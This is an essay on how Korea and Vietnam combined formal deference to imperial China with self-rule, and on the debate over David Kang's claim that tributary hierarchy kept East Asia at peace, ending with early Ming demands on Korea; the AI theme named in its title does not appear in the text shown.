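# Formal deference and self-rule: Korea, Vietnam and imperial China, and what the case suggests about AI powers

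## How tribute and investiture worked

Between the tenth century and the end of the nineteenth, the kings of Korea and Vietnam acknowledged the emperor of China as their superior, and for most of that time they governed their own countries. Each king regularly sent envoys to the Chinese capital with products of his country and a letter in literary Chinese, addressing the emperor as a subject would his lord. The envoys prostrated themselves at court. The king dated his letter by the emperor's calendar. Issuing a calendar was a ruler's right, so using the emperor's meant accepting his authority. In return, the emperor sent gifts, let the embassy trade, and recognised the king as his country's lawful ruler with a written patent and a seal.

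Historians call an overlord's recognition of another ruler investiture, and they call the whole relationship tributary. The overlord is the ruler who receives the tribute. Formal deference here means publicly acknowledging, in titles, letters and ceremonies, that another ruler ranks higher. Self-rule means controlling one's own succession, laws, taxes, officials and army, whatever one's formal rank.

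Trade helps explain why the lesser courts sent tribute early in the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). The Ming founders banned all foreign commerce outside tribute missions, as Cha (2011) explains in *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception?*, so a ruler who wanted Chinese goods legally had to send tribute. Most other dynasties also allowed private trade at the border. Chen (2019), in *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, infers from this that Korea and Vietnam did not send tribute mainly for commercial reasons. That seems right for the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) but less secure for the Ming because of the ban.

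Recognition probably mattered more. It gave a ruler some safety from China and helped him against rivals at home, because the emperor usually recognised only one king per country. The Nguyễn lords, who ran the southern half of Vietnam more or less independently from the seventeenth century, tried to send tribute to the Qing in 1702. The Qing turned them away because they considered the south part of the Lê king's realm, though he ruled in the north. A later Nguyễn lord took the title of king in 1744 and wanted to call himself "King of An Nam" (the Chinese name for Vietnam) in a letter to the Qing. His secretary objected that only the Lê held that title from the emperor, and the lord gave way. *From regional identity to national designation* (Trần 2024) recounts both episodes.

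The emperor's benefit from tribute is harder to understand, since he had to feed the embassies and pay for return gifts. In HJAS (2017), a special issue of the *Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies* on the tributary system, Saeyoung Park argues that tribute gave the Chinese court little power abroad but strengthened the emperor's claim to rule in the eyes of his own subjects.

That helps to explain why the court cared so much about manners. Ming officials modelled foreign relations on the Confucian family, with its distinctions between high and low, older and younger, and they put the Board of Rites in charge of tributary affairs. Envoys who could write the right documents and perform the right ceremonies were well received. Cha reports Ming complaints about other envoys who left their seats during banquets, clapped their hands and shook their legs. Korean envoys had the best reputation, and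 at the yearly distribution of the calendar Korea alone among the tributaries received copies, one royal calendar and a hundred ordinary ones. This was a real favour, since calendars were valued enough that in 1543 students at the national university in the Chinese capital demonstrated because they thought the copies had been shared out unfairly.

Koreans called the policy *sadae*, "serving the great". The term comes from an old Chinese text on relations between states, in which the great state nourishes the small one and the small one serves the great. Because both states had duties, a Korean official could use the same doctrine to remind the emperor of his own. The companion term, *kyorin*, meant friendship with a neighbour of equal standing, and Korea applied it to Japan.

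### The dynasties

| Period in China | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Song, 960–1279 | Goryeo (918–1392) | Đinh, Early Lê, Lý and Trần, from 968 |
| Yuan (Mongol), 1271–1368 | Goryeo | Trần |
| Ming, 1368–1644 | Goryeo, then Joseon from 1392 | Trần to 1400; Hồ, 1400–1407; Ming occupation, 1407–1427; Later Lê from 1428, with the Mạc as rivals from 1527 |
| Qing (Manchu), 1644–1912 | Joseon, to 1910 | Later Lê to 1789; Tây Sơn to 1802; Nguyễn, 1802–1945 |

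Vietnam had been Chinese territory for most of a thousand years when local warlords broke away in the tenth century. One of them, Đinh Bộ Lĩnh, sent envoys to the Song court in 973 and 975, and the court soon invested him. For the next two centuries the Song gave Vietnamese rulers titles fit for a frontier general or a prince of the empire. They did not grant the title King of An Nam until 1174 or 1175 (sources differ). The new title was in practice a promotion because it recognized the ruler as having a country of his own, though it sounds like a demotion beside his own name for that country, Đại Việt ("Great Việt").

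The founder of Korea's Joseon dynasty sought Ming recognition after taking the throne in 1392 and asked the Ming court to choose between two names for his state. Joseon transferred its allegiance to the Manchus in 1637, seven years before they took Beijing. France later forced Vietnam to end its tributary relationship with China, and Japan ended Korea's through the Treaty of Shimonoseki after defeating the Qing in 1894–1895.

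### One request for investiture, 1801–1804

The procedure is easiest to follow in a case where the two sides argued over it, and Trần has reconstructed one from Vietnamese records and the Qing archives. The applicant for investiture was Nguyễn Phúc Ánh, heir of the southern lords, better known by his reign name, Gia Long. He had spent two decades fighting the Tây Sơn, rebels who had overthrown the rulers of both halves of the country and then obtained Qing investiture themselves.

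Nguyễn Ánh's generals urged him in 1798 to open contact with the Qing, mainly so that the emperor would not send troops to help the Tây Sơn. A chance came in 1801, when a man from Guangdong drifted ashore at Hội An. The Nguyễn helped him home and gave him a letter thanking the emperor for earlier kindness to Nguyễn castaways. The Jiaqing emperor still recognised the Tây Sơn and did not want contact with the Nguyễn, so he had his governor-general reply that such help was routine and did not need reporting to the throne. Border governors were the first point of contact for foreign courts, but according to Chen, Qing rules barred them from writing to a tributary state without authorisation.

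By the middle of 1802 Gia Long was winning, and he tried again with better gifts. His envoys brought to Guangdong three Chinese pirates whom the Tây Sơn had supported, along with the seals and edicts that Qing emperors had granted to the Tây Sơn and that the Tây Sơn had left in their fallen capital. In response, Jiaqing condemned the Tây Sơn king for collaborating with pirates and for disrespect in abandoning the seals, and ordered his officials to detain him if he crossed the border. But Jiaqing refused Gia Long's gifts because the Nguyễn domain was not on the list of tributary states, and only rulers on the list could pay tribute. He asked for a proper embassy to request investiture and a fuller history of the family. He also wanted to know who Gia Long was, since reports had used two different names, and the governor of Guangxi had to establish that both belonged to one man.

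The formal embassy set out in the eleventh lunar month of 1802 to ask for recognition and a new name for the country, Nam Việt ("Southern Việt"). Once the governor's report reached Beijing, Jiaqing quickly accepted the new vassal but balked at the name. An ancient kingdom called Nam Việt had covered Guangdong and Guangxi, which were now Qing provinces. Within two days his ministers had debated the matter and the Grand Council, the emperor's inner group of advisers, had drafted instructions. The governor was to find out whether Gia Long didn't know about the old kingdom or was testing the Qing in the hope of retaking its land. Officials along the southern coast and border received secret orders to prepare for a surprise attack.

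Gia Long's envoys said that he had never heard of the ancient kingdom and only wanted a luckier name than An Nam, whose recent rulers had not lasted. The governor suspected that they were improvising and obtained a letter from Gia Long himself, who wrote that his ancestors had built their state in the south and that he would not abandon their enterprise. According to the Vietnamese court chronicle, he would have given up the tributary relationship rather than be King of An Nam. In 1803 Jiaqing settled the dispute by reversing the requested name, Nam Việt, to Việt Nam.

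The last step was the ceremony. Cao (2016) records in *Bài chế văn phong vương của vua Gia Khánh* that in 1804 a Qing mission, led by an envoy whom the Vietnamese called Tề Bố Sâm, travelled to Vietnam and proclaimed Gia Long king. Afterwards the Qing still mostly called the country An Nam, according to Taylor (2013) in *The Nguyen dynasty*.

Jiaqing recognized Gia Long only after Gia Long had won the war. He tried to stay neutral in the fighting and kept treating the Tây Sơn as the lawful rulers until they had lost. Gia Long deferred and bargained in the same letters, and he got most of what he wanted. The case is not typical in every detail, since a son who succeeded his father in an established dynasty presumably had a much easier time than the founder of a new one.

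### How often the envoys travelled

Once the relationship existed, embassies maintained it. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, count 74 Vietnamese missions to the Ming between 1368 and 1644, or one every 3.7 years, and 42 to the Qing between 1644 and 1839, or one every 4.6 years. The missions were unevenly spaced. Vietnam sent thirteen during the thirty-year reign of the first Ming emperor but only one during the reign of Yongle (1403–1424), whose armies occupied Vietnam for much of that time. Excluding the two decades of occupation, Vietnam sent a mission to the Ming about every three and a half years.

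A mission could include hundreds of people, among them scholar-officials, interpreters and physicians. The envoys travelled for months and then typically spent another six months in Beijing, holding meetings and collecting information before the long journey home. Being selected was the high point of a Vietnamese official's career.

Korea sent embassies to the Chinese capital every year, and in most years more than one, many times as often as Vietnam did. The Ming and Qing expected an embassy from Ryukyu, the island kingdom in what is now Okinawa, once every two years. Frequency was partly a mark of favour, not simply a heavier burden of submission, because the Chinese court allowed higher-ranking countries to come more often and gave their envoys better trading rights. The embassies were also expensive, and the Joseon treasury at times struggled to pay for the gifts.

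Kang and colleagues read each mission as a fresh acknowledgement of China's higher rank. That is fair, because the ceremony had no other official meaning. But the number of missions does not show why they continued. A court could have sent 74 missions because it believed in the emperor's superiority, feared his army or liked the profits.

### Rank and control

The English word "tribute" suggests a tax, and therefore an overlord who governed. Song, in *‘Tributary’ from a Multilateral and Multilayered Perspective*, traces the word to the Latin *tributum*, a levy the Roman state imposed on its citizens. He prefers the Chinese term *zongfan*, which comes from the ranking of branches within an imperial clan. Korean and Vietnamese kings sent gifts to China and taxed their own subjects. Under an ordinary tributary relationship, the Chinese treasury did not collect taxes from Korean or Vietnamese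 farmers.

The emperor's higher rank came closest to giving him control at succession, because a new king had to ask for recognition and the emperor could delay or refuse it. This power gave him less control than it suggests. Cha notes that when usurpers in Vietnam killed a king whom the Ming had invested, the first Ming emperor knew about it but could do little except reject the country's tribute several times. Song gives the Korean example of Kwanghaegun, who became king in 1608 against the Ming's preference and was deposed by a rival faction in 1623. The charges against him included disloyalty to the Ming, but Song argues from the Korean court annals that domestic factional rivalry caused the coup.

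Each court normally judged its own people, but cases that crossed the border led to compromises. When Koreans crossed into Qing territory and killed someone, the Korean king sent a special envoy with an account of the case. After an imperial decree, officials of both countries held a joint trial on the Chinese side, or the Koreans tried the case at home. When Chinese boats fished illegally off Korea in 1701, the Qing told the Koreans to check the boats' papers, record names and places of origin, and report to the Board of Rites. Local officials in China then punished the offenders. Chen, who describes these procedures, concludes that China generally did not interfere in the internal affairs of its tributaries. But the ceremonies did not prevent the Ming from annexing Vietnam for two decades.

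Korea and Vietnam also controlled their own armies and their dealings with third parties. Vietnamese kings fought their own wars against Champa, the kingdom to their south, and by the eighteenth century the Chams were paying tribute to them. Korea dealt with Japan as an equal and with the Japanese island domain of Tsushima as an inferior. Korean officials made visitors from Tsushima bow to a wooden figure that stood for the Korean king, and ignored the visitors' request that the officials at least not stand next to it. Both countries thus copied the Chinese arrangement on a smaller scale, with themselves at the top.

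### Was there a "tribute system"?

The American historian John K. Fairbank set out the standard account of the tribute system in *The Chinese World Order*, a volume he edited in 1968. He proposed what he called a preliminary framework, in which tribute was the foundation of a distinctly Chinese international order. In this framework, neighbouring states stood around China in concentric rings, and the order lasted until Western powers replaced it with a system of treaties in the nineteenth century. The model also held that the Qing coped so badly with the West because they were used to ranking foreigners, while Western powers demanded treaties between equals.

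Many historians now think that Fairbank's model of the tribute system turned a variety of practices into one fixed institution. Peter Perdue has argued along these lines, as has Joshua Van Lieu in the Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies. Van Lieu asks whether "China" or "Korea" can count as the same actor over several centuries, and he wants to distinguish tributary practice, which varied with the occasion, from an all-embracing system. He sees political scientists' recent revival of the model as a return to the views of nineteenth-century Western observers of China.

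Much of the doubters' evidence comes from Cha. Ming records list 144 tributary countries, but most sent only a few missions. The powers that threatened the Ming most, above all the Mongols, were never reliably part of the arrangement. An early seventeenth-century Ming writer could name only four dutiful tributaries (Korea, Ryukyu, Vietnam and one Mongol group), and Cha thinks that even Vietnam was on his list mainly because the Ming wanted quiet on that border. On this account Korea, the textbook case, looks like an exception. The editors of HJAS compare Korea to the nematode worm, which biologists study in the hope of learning about other organisms, but add that Korea "exercised too much agency" to serve as such a model.

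Chen defends the idea of a system, though he would rename it the "investiture-tribute system". Some critics have called the system wishful thinking by the Chinese court. Chen replies that Korea, Vietnam and Ryukyu accepted its forms over centuries, used them for practical business such as returning shipwrecked sailors, and built their own copies of it. This is a good reply to those critics but a weak one to Van Lieu, who can accept all of it and still deny that the same ceremonies meant the same thing in Seoul in 1400 and in Huế in 1804.

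The choice of name affects how we explain peace. If tribute was one system with rules that everyone accepted, the system might explain the peace among its members, which is close to Kang's claim that hierarchy kept the peace. If it was a set of separate bargains in a shared ceremonial language, each period of peace needs its own explanation. Cha's term, "tributary relations", is compatible with either view. Here, "tributary relationship" therefore means a relationship between one pair of courts, in which the lesser court sends missions with gifts and the emperor gives gifts, titles and permission to trade in return.

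## Kang's claim that hierarchy kept the peace, and the war counts behind it

The political scientist David Kang made the best-known case that tribute was a single system and that it kept the peace. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), he points out that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan hardly ever fought each other between 1368 and 1841, though they had the means to fight large wars. The period runs from the founding of the Ming to the First Opium War, which began what Turchin's *Pax Sinica AD 1368-1841* describes as a century of Western domination over China.

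### How accepted rank could prevent war

Kang argues that two states that agree on which of them ranks higher have one less thing to fight about. The higher state is regularly acknowledged as superior, so it would gain little more from conquest. The lower state gives that acknowledgement in exchange for running its own affairs. Neither has much reason to arm against the other. In *East Asian International Relations*, a 2012 summary of the book, Kang adds that China did not aim to expand at the expense of established neighbours with stable borders, and that the smaller states did not think of themselves as China's equals.

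Kang uses "hierarchy" to mean an unequal ranking that both the higher and the lower state accept, not just dominance. In their 2018 study of Vietnam, Kang and colleagues define it more strictly, as a political contract that settles how the parties divide what they might otherwise fight over, sets out how they will handle later disputes, and transfers some authority from the lower party to the higher.

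Realists, who explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them, expect no such arrangement to last. John Mearsheimer predicts that a much stronger state will probably conquer its weaker rival, and Kenneth Waltz predicts that the weaker states will work to restore a balance. A strong state also has difficulty making a believable promise not to use its strength later, which is known as the commitment problem. Kang and colleagues answer that under the tribute system China credibly committed not to exploit states that accepted its authority. They don't explain what made the commitments credible, which is the step their argument most depends on. They explicitly set aside the question of when and why a dominant power restrains itself, and ask only what a hierarchy looks like once it exists. The first Ming emperor instructed his descendants not to invade fifteen named countries,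 including Vietnam and Korea, but his son annexed Vietnam.

Kang writes that East Asia saw plenty of violence, but mostly between China and the seminomadic peoples to its north and west. He explains this pattern partly by geography and partly by culture. Korea and Vietnam had agreed borders with China, with clear responsibilities on each side. Both borders date from the eleventh century and still roughly hold. The steppe had a frontier instead, a wide zone where one state's control faded into another's. Korea, Vietnam and Japan also borrowed Chinese writing and, at one time or another, Chinese forms of government, while the steppe peoples resisted Confucian ideas.

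Kang's main count in the book is two major wars between "Sinicized" states, his term for states that had adopted Chinese culture and institutions. These were the Ming war in Vietnam of 1407–1428 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592–1598. Without Vietnam, only the Japanese invasion remains.

### What the datasets contain

Kang took his first numbers from a Chinese reference work, the *Chronology of Wars in China Through Successive Dynasties*, which military historians compiled from the court annals. He drew about 800 entries from it for his 2010 book, and later added a similar South Korean work, *Wars of the Korean People*. His 2014 paper, *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, uses more than 950 Chinese and Korean entries covering 473 years. In it he warned against treating every entry as a war, because the Chinese chronology mixes major campaigns with minor incidents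 and even lists some events in which nobody used force.

In *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016) expanded the Chinese and Korean data to more than 1,100 entries. They conclude that relations among the states influenced by China were unusually peaceful and credit a shared acceptance of a Confucian hierarchy. They also present the data as direct evidence that such hierarchies are stable because of cultural consensus and not simply because one side is much stronger. I would accept a count of wars as evidence for the first conclusion, that relations were unusually peaceful.

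The war count can't establish the second conclusion, that hierarchy caused the peace, because China was also much stronger than its neighbours throughout the period, and its strength could explain the same count. Kelly, in *A 'Confucian Long Peace' in pre-Western East Asia?* (2012), had already noted that Chinese military dominance would explain such a peace fairly well on realist terms.

The 2018 study added Vietnam. The project's page, USC's *Early Modern East Asian Dataset*, lists a combined total of apparently 1,400 entries (printed as "14,00"). For Vietnam, Kang and colleagues used a single court chronicle. Scholars under the official Phan Thanh Giản drafted it in 1859 on Emperor Tự Đức's orders, and the court published it in 1884. The compilers served the Nguyễn dynasty and wrote about its predecessors 70 to almost 500 years later. Kang and colleagues admit the source has limits, but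 they judge the alternatives about equally biased and less complete.

They coded each violent incident between 1365 and 1789 by participant and by type of conflict. Each participant has a two-digit code, with one digit for the type of political unit and one for the country, so a rebel group in Vietnam is 43 and the Ming state is 31. In modern datasets, a war usually means a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The chronicle has no casualty figures, so the coders read each entry and decided whether it described a war of conquest or major mobilisation, or only a border skirmish. They classed a Cham raid of 1444 as a skirmish and the fall of the Cham capital in 1446 as a war, but concede that the line is not always obvious.

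| Type of conflict | Incidents | Share of all 279 | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 24.7% | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 35.8% | 56 |
| Struggle between dynasties or claimants | 89 | 31.9% | 64 |
| Conflict without a Vietnamese dynasty | 3 | 1.1% | 3 |

External conflicts thus make up 31.2% of the incidents, and Kang and colleagues conclude that Vietnamese rulers worried more about enemies at home than about foreign ones. The table supports that conclusion, but it gives weaker support to their further claim that China hardly figured in Vietnam's security concerns. They report that China accounts for 8.4% of participants, but those participants include the Vietnamese state itself, which appears in nearly every incident and makes up 45.9% of the total. Among foreign states, China appears 47 times, Champa 30 and Laos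 6, so by this measure Vietnam fought China more often than any other foreign state. If no incident lists the Chinese state twice, China took part in about one in six incidents.

In fairness to Kang and colleagues, most of the interstate fighting in the chronicle comes from the Ming occupation, and China's count would be much lower without those two decades. But the occupation also shows a problem with counting years of war. Any year of Ming rule without a rebellion would count as peaceful, so a measure of peace can improve when a country loses its self-rule.

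The study also gives two totals for years of interstate war, with no explanation of the difference. The introduction gives 27 years, or 7% of the period, and the table gives 39 years, or 9.2%. The discrepancy matters little, since both figures are low and both include wars with Champa and Laos.

### The seven hypotheses

Kang and colleagues set out seven hypotheses about what one should see with or without a hierarchy, and compare them with the Vietnamese record.

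| Hypothesis | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|
| 1. In a stable hierarchy, both sides openly recognise their ranks | Investiture and regular embassies |
| 2. Hierarchy outlasts dominance without hierarchy | Eight centuries of formally unequal relations |
| 3. Without hierarchy, the stronger state tries to conquer the weaker | Only one Chinese attempt at conquest, 1407–1427 |
| 4. Without hierarchy, the weaker state arms against the stronger | Few Vietnamese fortifications or war plans aimed at China |
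| 5. Without hierarchy, weaker states ally against the strongest | Champa asked China for help against Vietnam |
| 6. In a stable hierarchy, the dominant state intervenes to support the ruler, who welcomes it | Appeals from Vietnam came before the expeditions of 1407 and 1788 |
| 7. The lower state comes to resemble the higher in its institutions | Vietnam organised its government around six ministries, as China did |

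Hardly anyone disputes the first and last of these. The evidence for hypothesis 2 depends on the starting date. Eight centuries of unequal relations must include the thirteenth, when the Mongol rulers of China invaded Vietnam three times, but the dataset begins in 1365, after those invasions. Kang and colleagues' evidence that the relationship was peaceful therefore covers a shorter period than the one they use to show that it lasted.

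Hypothesis 6 fits the beginnings of the interventions better than their endings. In 1407 an appeal for help against a usurper led to annexation. Kang and colleagues write of the 1788 expedition that the Chinese "left immediately", but the history they quote describes a Vietnamese army driving the Qing troops, who were preparing to withdraw, back across the Red River.

The argument rests mainly on Hypotheses 3 to 5, which infer hierarchy from its expected effects. The reasoning is that without hierarchy, strong states conquer and weak states arm themselves. China seldom tried to conquer Vietnam and Vietnam seldom armed against China, so there must have been hierarchy. The logic is valid, but it depends on the premise that only hierarchy could have produced this restraint. Someone who thinks China stayed away because conquest was expensive, or because it had enemies elsewhere, can accept all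 the evidence and still reject that premise.

Hypothesis 4 also rests mostly on an absence of evidence, and the Chinese side, at least, did think about Vietnam in military terms. According to a 1599 Ming gazetteer for the border province of Guangxi, only the strength of the local chiefs' troops kept the Vietnamese from encroaching. Jiaqing's secret order during the Nam Việt dispute is a later example.

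### Which wars belong in the count

Victoria Hui, a political scientist at Notre Dame, has made the most detailed attack on the headline figure of two. She quotes the gazetteer of 1599 as part of it. Hui (2018), in *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, a conference paper, goes back to the table in Kang's book, which lists six "major wars in East Asia":

- the Chinese invasion of Vietnam, 1407–1428
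- the Japanese invasion of Korea, 1592–1598
- the Manchu conquest of China, 1618–1644
- the Manchu invasions of Korea, 1627 and 1637
- the Chinese conquest of Xinjiang, 1690 and 1757
- the Opium War, 1839–1841

Kang counts only the first two because in each of the others one side was not a Sinicized state. Hui accepts leaving out the Opium War, which involved a European power, but she would count the other three. Her main evidence is how the Manchus are classified. They count as nomads when they invade Korea and conquer the Ming, but as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang a few decades later. Many people in Korea, Japan and Vietnam still thought of them as barbarians after 1644. If the Manchus were outsiders, an outsider dynasty led the supposed Confucian peace for most of its last two centuries. But if they could become insiders, it is hard to see why the wars that brought them to power should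 not count.

Kang's book justifies the distinction by four marks of a state: fixed boundaries, state institutions, shared international rules and Confucian culture. Hui finds only differences of degree in each. The Mongol leader Altan Khan promised in 1571 to respect the Ming border. The Zunghars, the western Mongols whom the Qing destroyed in Xinjiang, built up their own administration, while Kang himself describes Japan as less statist than Korea or Vietnam. He also writes that the nomads accepted the larger rules of the tribute system. Japan fits the cultural mark poorly too, because it never fully embraced the Confucian order and the Ming expelled it from the Chinese world in 1621.

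Hui calls the distinction racist and inaccurate, since Chinese officials used the same language of civilised and barbarous peoples to justify their campaigns. Even if Kang rejected the charge of racism, he would still have to answer the objection about classification.

*East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (Hui 2017) adds a war that is missing from Kang's table, the Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788–1789. By 1788 the Manchus had ruled China for over a century, so the objection that they were nomads no longer applies. Kang's book discusses the expedition and reports that the sources disagree about its size. According to Chinese records, about 5,000 of 8,000 men returned, while Vietnamese records put the invading force at 200,000. Kang might once have left the expedition out as a small intervention in a civil war, but that is hard to maintain now, because he and his colleagues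 later gave the fighting of 1788–1789 as an example of what they coded as a war.

| What counts | Wars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kang's rule | Ming in Vietnam, Japan in Korea | 2 |
| Kang's rule with the omitted expedition | The same two, Qing in Vietnam | 3 |
| Manchus and Zunghars count as states | Kang's two, Manchu conquest of China, Manchu invasions of Korea, conquest of Xinjiang | 5 |
| Manchus and Zunghars count, with the omitted expedition | The same five, Qing in Vietnam | 6 |
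| Neither Japan nor the Manchus ever count as Sinicized | Ming in Vietnam | 1 |

The totals of three and five are Hui's, and combining her objections gives six and one. Three looks like the best count on Kang's own terms. Hui admits that three wars in 474 years would still make the region look very peaceful, so the recount alone does not refute Kang.

The classification matters more when one looks at pairs of countries. Four countries make six pairs, but only China and Korea, and China and Vietnam, shared a land border. Japan and Vietnam had few opportunities to fight each other, so their peace needs little explaining. China and Vietnam fought two wars. Korea and its northern neighbour fought none only if one excludes the Manchu invasions, which made the Manchus Korea's overlord.

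Other scholars have counted wars over a different period, 1598 to 1894. Arrighi, in *The Five-Hundred Years’ Peace*, finds only three brief wars involving China in those years, two with Burma and the one with Vietnam in 1788–1789. Gigante, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace*, use the same dates for a new dataset on China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam, with separate indexes of peace and conflict. But the period begins with the end of Japan's invasion of Korea and ends with the start of the next war between China and Japan. Almost any region would look calmer if the dates ran from the end of one large war to the start of the next.

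Members of the same team restated the thesis for a general audience in *The Lessons of the Long Confucian Peace* (*Foreign Affairs*, May 2026). They report that the Confucian states, now including Ryukyu, fought one another only 22 times in about 300 years, and they name Confucianism as the key to the peace. They describe the 22 as 4% of the nearly 200 wars and conflicts in which these states took part, but 22 out of 200 is 11%, and 4% would require a total of about 550. The essay also makes a stronger claim than the journal article behind it, in which Gigante and colleagues describe the relations as often tenuous and rooted in shared interests, with little spirit of communal cooperation.

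### The missing comparison

Even an agreed count of wars would not show that hierarchy caused the peace, because we would also need to know how often the same states fought without it. Kang and colleagues write that they do not address whether hierarchy implies peace, because China was in a hierarchic relationship with Vietnam throughout the period they studied, and a test would need a time when it was not. Yet later in the same article they attribute the stability largely to the "pacifying nature" of the tribute system, a claim their data do not support.

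Kang's book relies on a comparison with the steppe peoples, but they differed from Koreans and Vietnamese in many ways besides their attitude to rank. They were mobile, could combine quickly into large confederations, and had no agreed border with China for most of the period. Some of them also sent tribute. Kang argues that tribute worked less well with them because they resisted Confucian culture, but that attributes the difference to culture rather than rank.

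Japan offers a better comparison, though a small one. China and Japan had no agreed ranking after 1621, and they fought no war until 1894. Korea dealt with Japan as an equal, and they fought no war in that period either. The Qing did send an army into Vietnam, a tributary. The sea between Japan and its neighbours may explain much of Japan's peace with them, as may Japan's own politics. Still, these few cases do not suggest that accepting a lower rank made a country safer than refusing one.

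Earlier, the Song recognised a Vietnamese ruler in the 970s, invaded in 981, and invaded again in 1077 after a Vietnamese attack on Guangxi. Hui argues from cases like these that a constant cause cannot explain a varying outcome. If shared Confucian norms prevent war, they should have prevented these wars. That is too strict, because a norm can make war rarer without ruling it out. But Kang's claim is then about the rate of war, and testing it requires another rate for comparison.

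Kang's best reply comes from court debates. Kang and colleagues argue that if the Chinese had wanted Vietnam but lacked the strength to take it, their officials should have kept discussing whether an invasion could succeed. In ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, an interview about his later book with Xinru Ma, *Beyond Power Transitions*, Kang says he has been reading the Ming and Qing court records and finds almost no discussion in the Qing records of invading or annexing Vietnam. Officials instead debated which Vietnamese faction to recognise. This is evidence against the idea that China wanted to conquer Vietnam but couldn't. It is less useful against the view that the Ming defeat of 1427 had settled the matter, since officials seldom debate a policy that everybody considers hopeless.

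In the same interview, Jordan Schneider, one of the hosts, suggested that Korea and Vietnam may have survived, when Yunnan, Tibet and Xinjiang did not, simply because they were remote and unimportant enough. Kang answered that shared norms and expectations governed these relationships, rather than relative power. Schneider objected that China's overwhelming size was the constant that made the norms possible. "You're absolutely right," Kang said, and described a system in which one enormous state's neighbours had to work out how to survive alongside it, whether or not they liked it. This position is more modest than the 2016 study's, because it makes Chinese power a condition of the peace.

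### Did the neighbours accept their rank?

Kang's claim depends on lower-ranked states accepting the hierarchy, and he has challenged sceptics to show that Korea and Vietnam were "placating China culturally while inwardly seething with resentment". Hui (2023) responds in *‘Getting Asia right’* with Korean evidence, much of it from the political scientist Ji-Young Lee. When a Ming envoy brought King Kongmin of Goryeo an edict and a stone marking Korea's subordinate status, the king avoided him and later threw the stone away. In 1370 Kongmin agreed to become a Ming tributary, but he also ordered a campaign into disputed territory despite a Ming warning.

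These examples show that a king could perform deference without believing in it, and that the Chinese could not easily tell the difference, though they don't show what most Korean officials felt over five centuries. Hui also notices that Kang quotes with approval the historian Truong Buu Lam, who wrote that Vietnamese kings became tributaries to avoid Chinese intervention in their affairs. If so, public submission was enough, and the kings' private opinion of the emperor hardly mattered. That would be a weaker thesis than Kang's, since it requires formal deference but no shared belief in the ranking.

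It is also consistent with precautions that should have been unnecessary if Kang is right. According to Hui, Joseon formally adopted *sadae* after hearing that the Ming had invaded Vietnam. King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming with the utmost integrity, and to strengthen the fortifications and store supplies.

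## Korea and the early Ming, 1388–1592: deference used to influence the emperor

Korea and the Ming dynasty nearly went to war before Korea became the dynasty's best-behaved tributary. In 1387 Ming troops conquered Liaodong, the region across the Yalu River from Korea, and each side had some claim to land the other held or wanted. Korean officials remembered that the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo had ruled much of what is now Manchuria. The Ming saw themselves as heirs to everything the Mongols had held, including the north-east of the Korean peninsula. Early in 1388 Hongwu, the first Ming emperor (1368–1398), announced that he would put a command post at Cheollyeong pass, far south of the Yalu.

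### The army that turned back

King U of Goryeo and his chief general, Choe Yeong, decided to attack Liaodong before the Ming could move south. When a nobleman objected, Choe had him beaten and killed. Yi Seong-gye, the general they chose to lead the attack, objected too. According to *A Flying Dragon*, Robinson and Ji's (2023) biography of Yi, he gave four reasons: a small country should not challenge a large one, summer was a bad time to raise an army, Japanese pirates would take advantage while the troops were away, and the rains would loosen the glue in the soldiers' bows and expose the men to disease.

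Three of these reasons are purely practical, and even the first could mean either that defying a superior is wrong or that Korea would lose. Yi also may not have stated them so neatly. The speech comes from court annals that historians compiled soon after his death at the insistence of his son, King T'aejong, who wanted his father, the dynasty's founder, to look good.

The king sent Yi north anyway, with about 50,000 men. At the Yalu, Yi turned the army round, marched on the capital and seized power. In 1392 he took the throne himself and founded Joseon. Historians call him King Taejo.

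Taejo's dynasty kept the disputed land south of the Yalu. He had favoured a trade in which Korea would drop its claims north of the river and the Ming would build nothing south of it. In February 1388, before the army marched, a Korean envoy took roughly this offer to the Ming and argued that the land around Cheollyeong had always been Korean and lay too close to the capital to give away. According to Robinson and Ji, the Ming replied that the Korean position was reasonable. They would not cancel the command post, but for the time being they would build only north of the Yalu. By the end of Taejo's reign in 1398, both courts treated the Yalu and the Tumen, the river to its east, as the border. Deference probably made the offer easier for the Ming to accept, but Korea gave up its claim to Liaodong in exchange for the land.

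### What the Ming asked for

The Ming began demanding large payments from Korea before the crisis and continued for decades after it. The figures below come from Robinson and Ji up to 1394, and after that from *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of the Yongle emperor.

| Year | What the Ming demanded or received | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1379 | Each year: 100 catties of gold (about 60 kg), 10,000 taels of silver (about 375 kg), 100 horses and 10,000 rolls of hemp. Also 1,000 horses to atone for the murder of a Ming envoy | Goryeo sent large shipments, and the Ming repeatedly turned them back at the border |
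| 1383 | Five years of arrears: 5,000 horses, 50,000 rolls of hemp, and the gold and silver | Goryeo offered 3,000 horses and a promise of the rest, and the Ming later settled for less |
| 1388 | 1,000 girls, 1,000 boys and 1,000 eunuchs | Goryeo refused |
| 1394 | 25 named men, accused of banditry and spying | Joseon refused and sent five eunuchs and some silk robes |
| 1408 | Five young women from the Korean gentry | They entered Yongle's palace |
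| 1417 and 1424 | Two more women, then 28 | The last group was also to serve Yongle's son and grandsons |
| 1423 | 10,000 horses | Yongle paid with silver and several thousand bolts of silk |

Gold and silver were especially hard to find. *Comforting fictions*, an article on the gap between Confucian language and actual power in Sino-Korean relations, notes that Koreans had to melt down Buddhist icons to meet the demand. The Ming gave up this part of the tribute in 1429 but went on asking for girls for the harem and boys to castrate for service at court. The article dates the end of all such "abnormal" practices to 1479, almost ninety years after Joseon first submitted.

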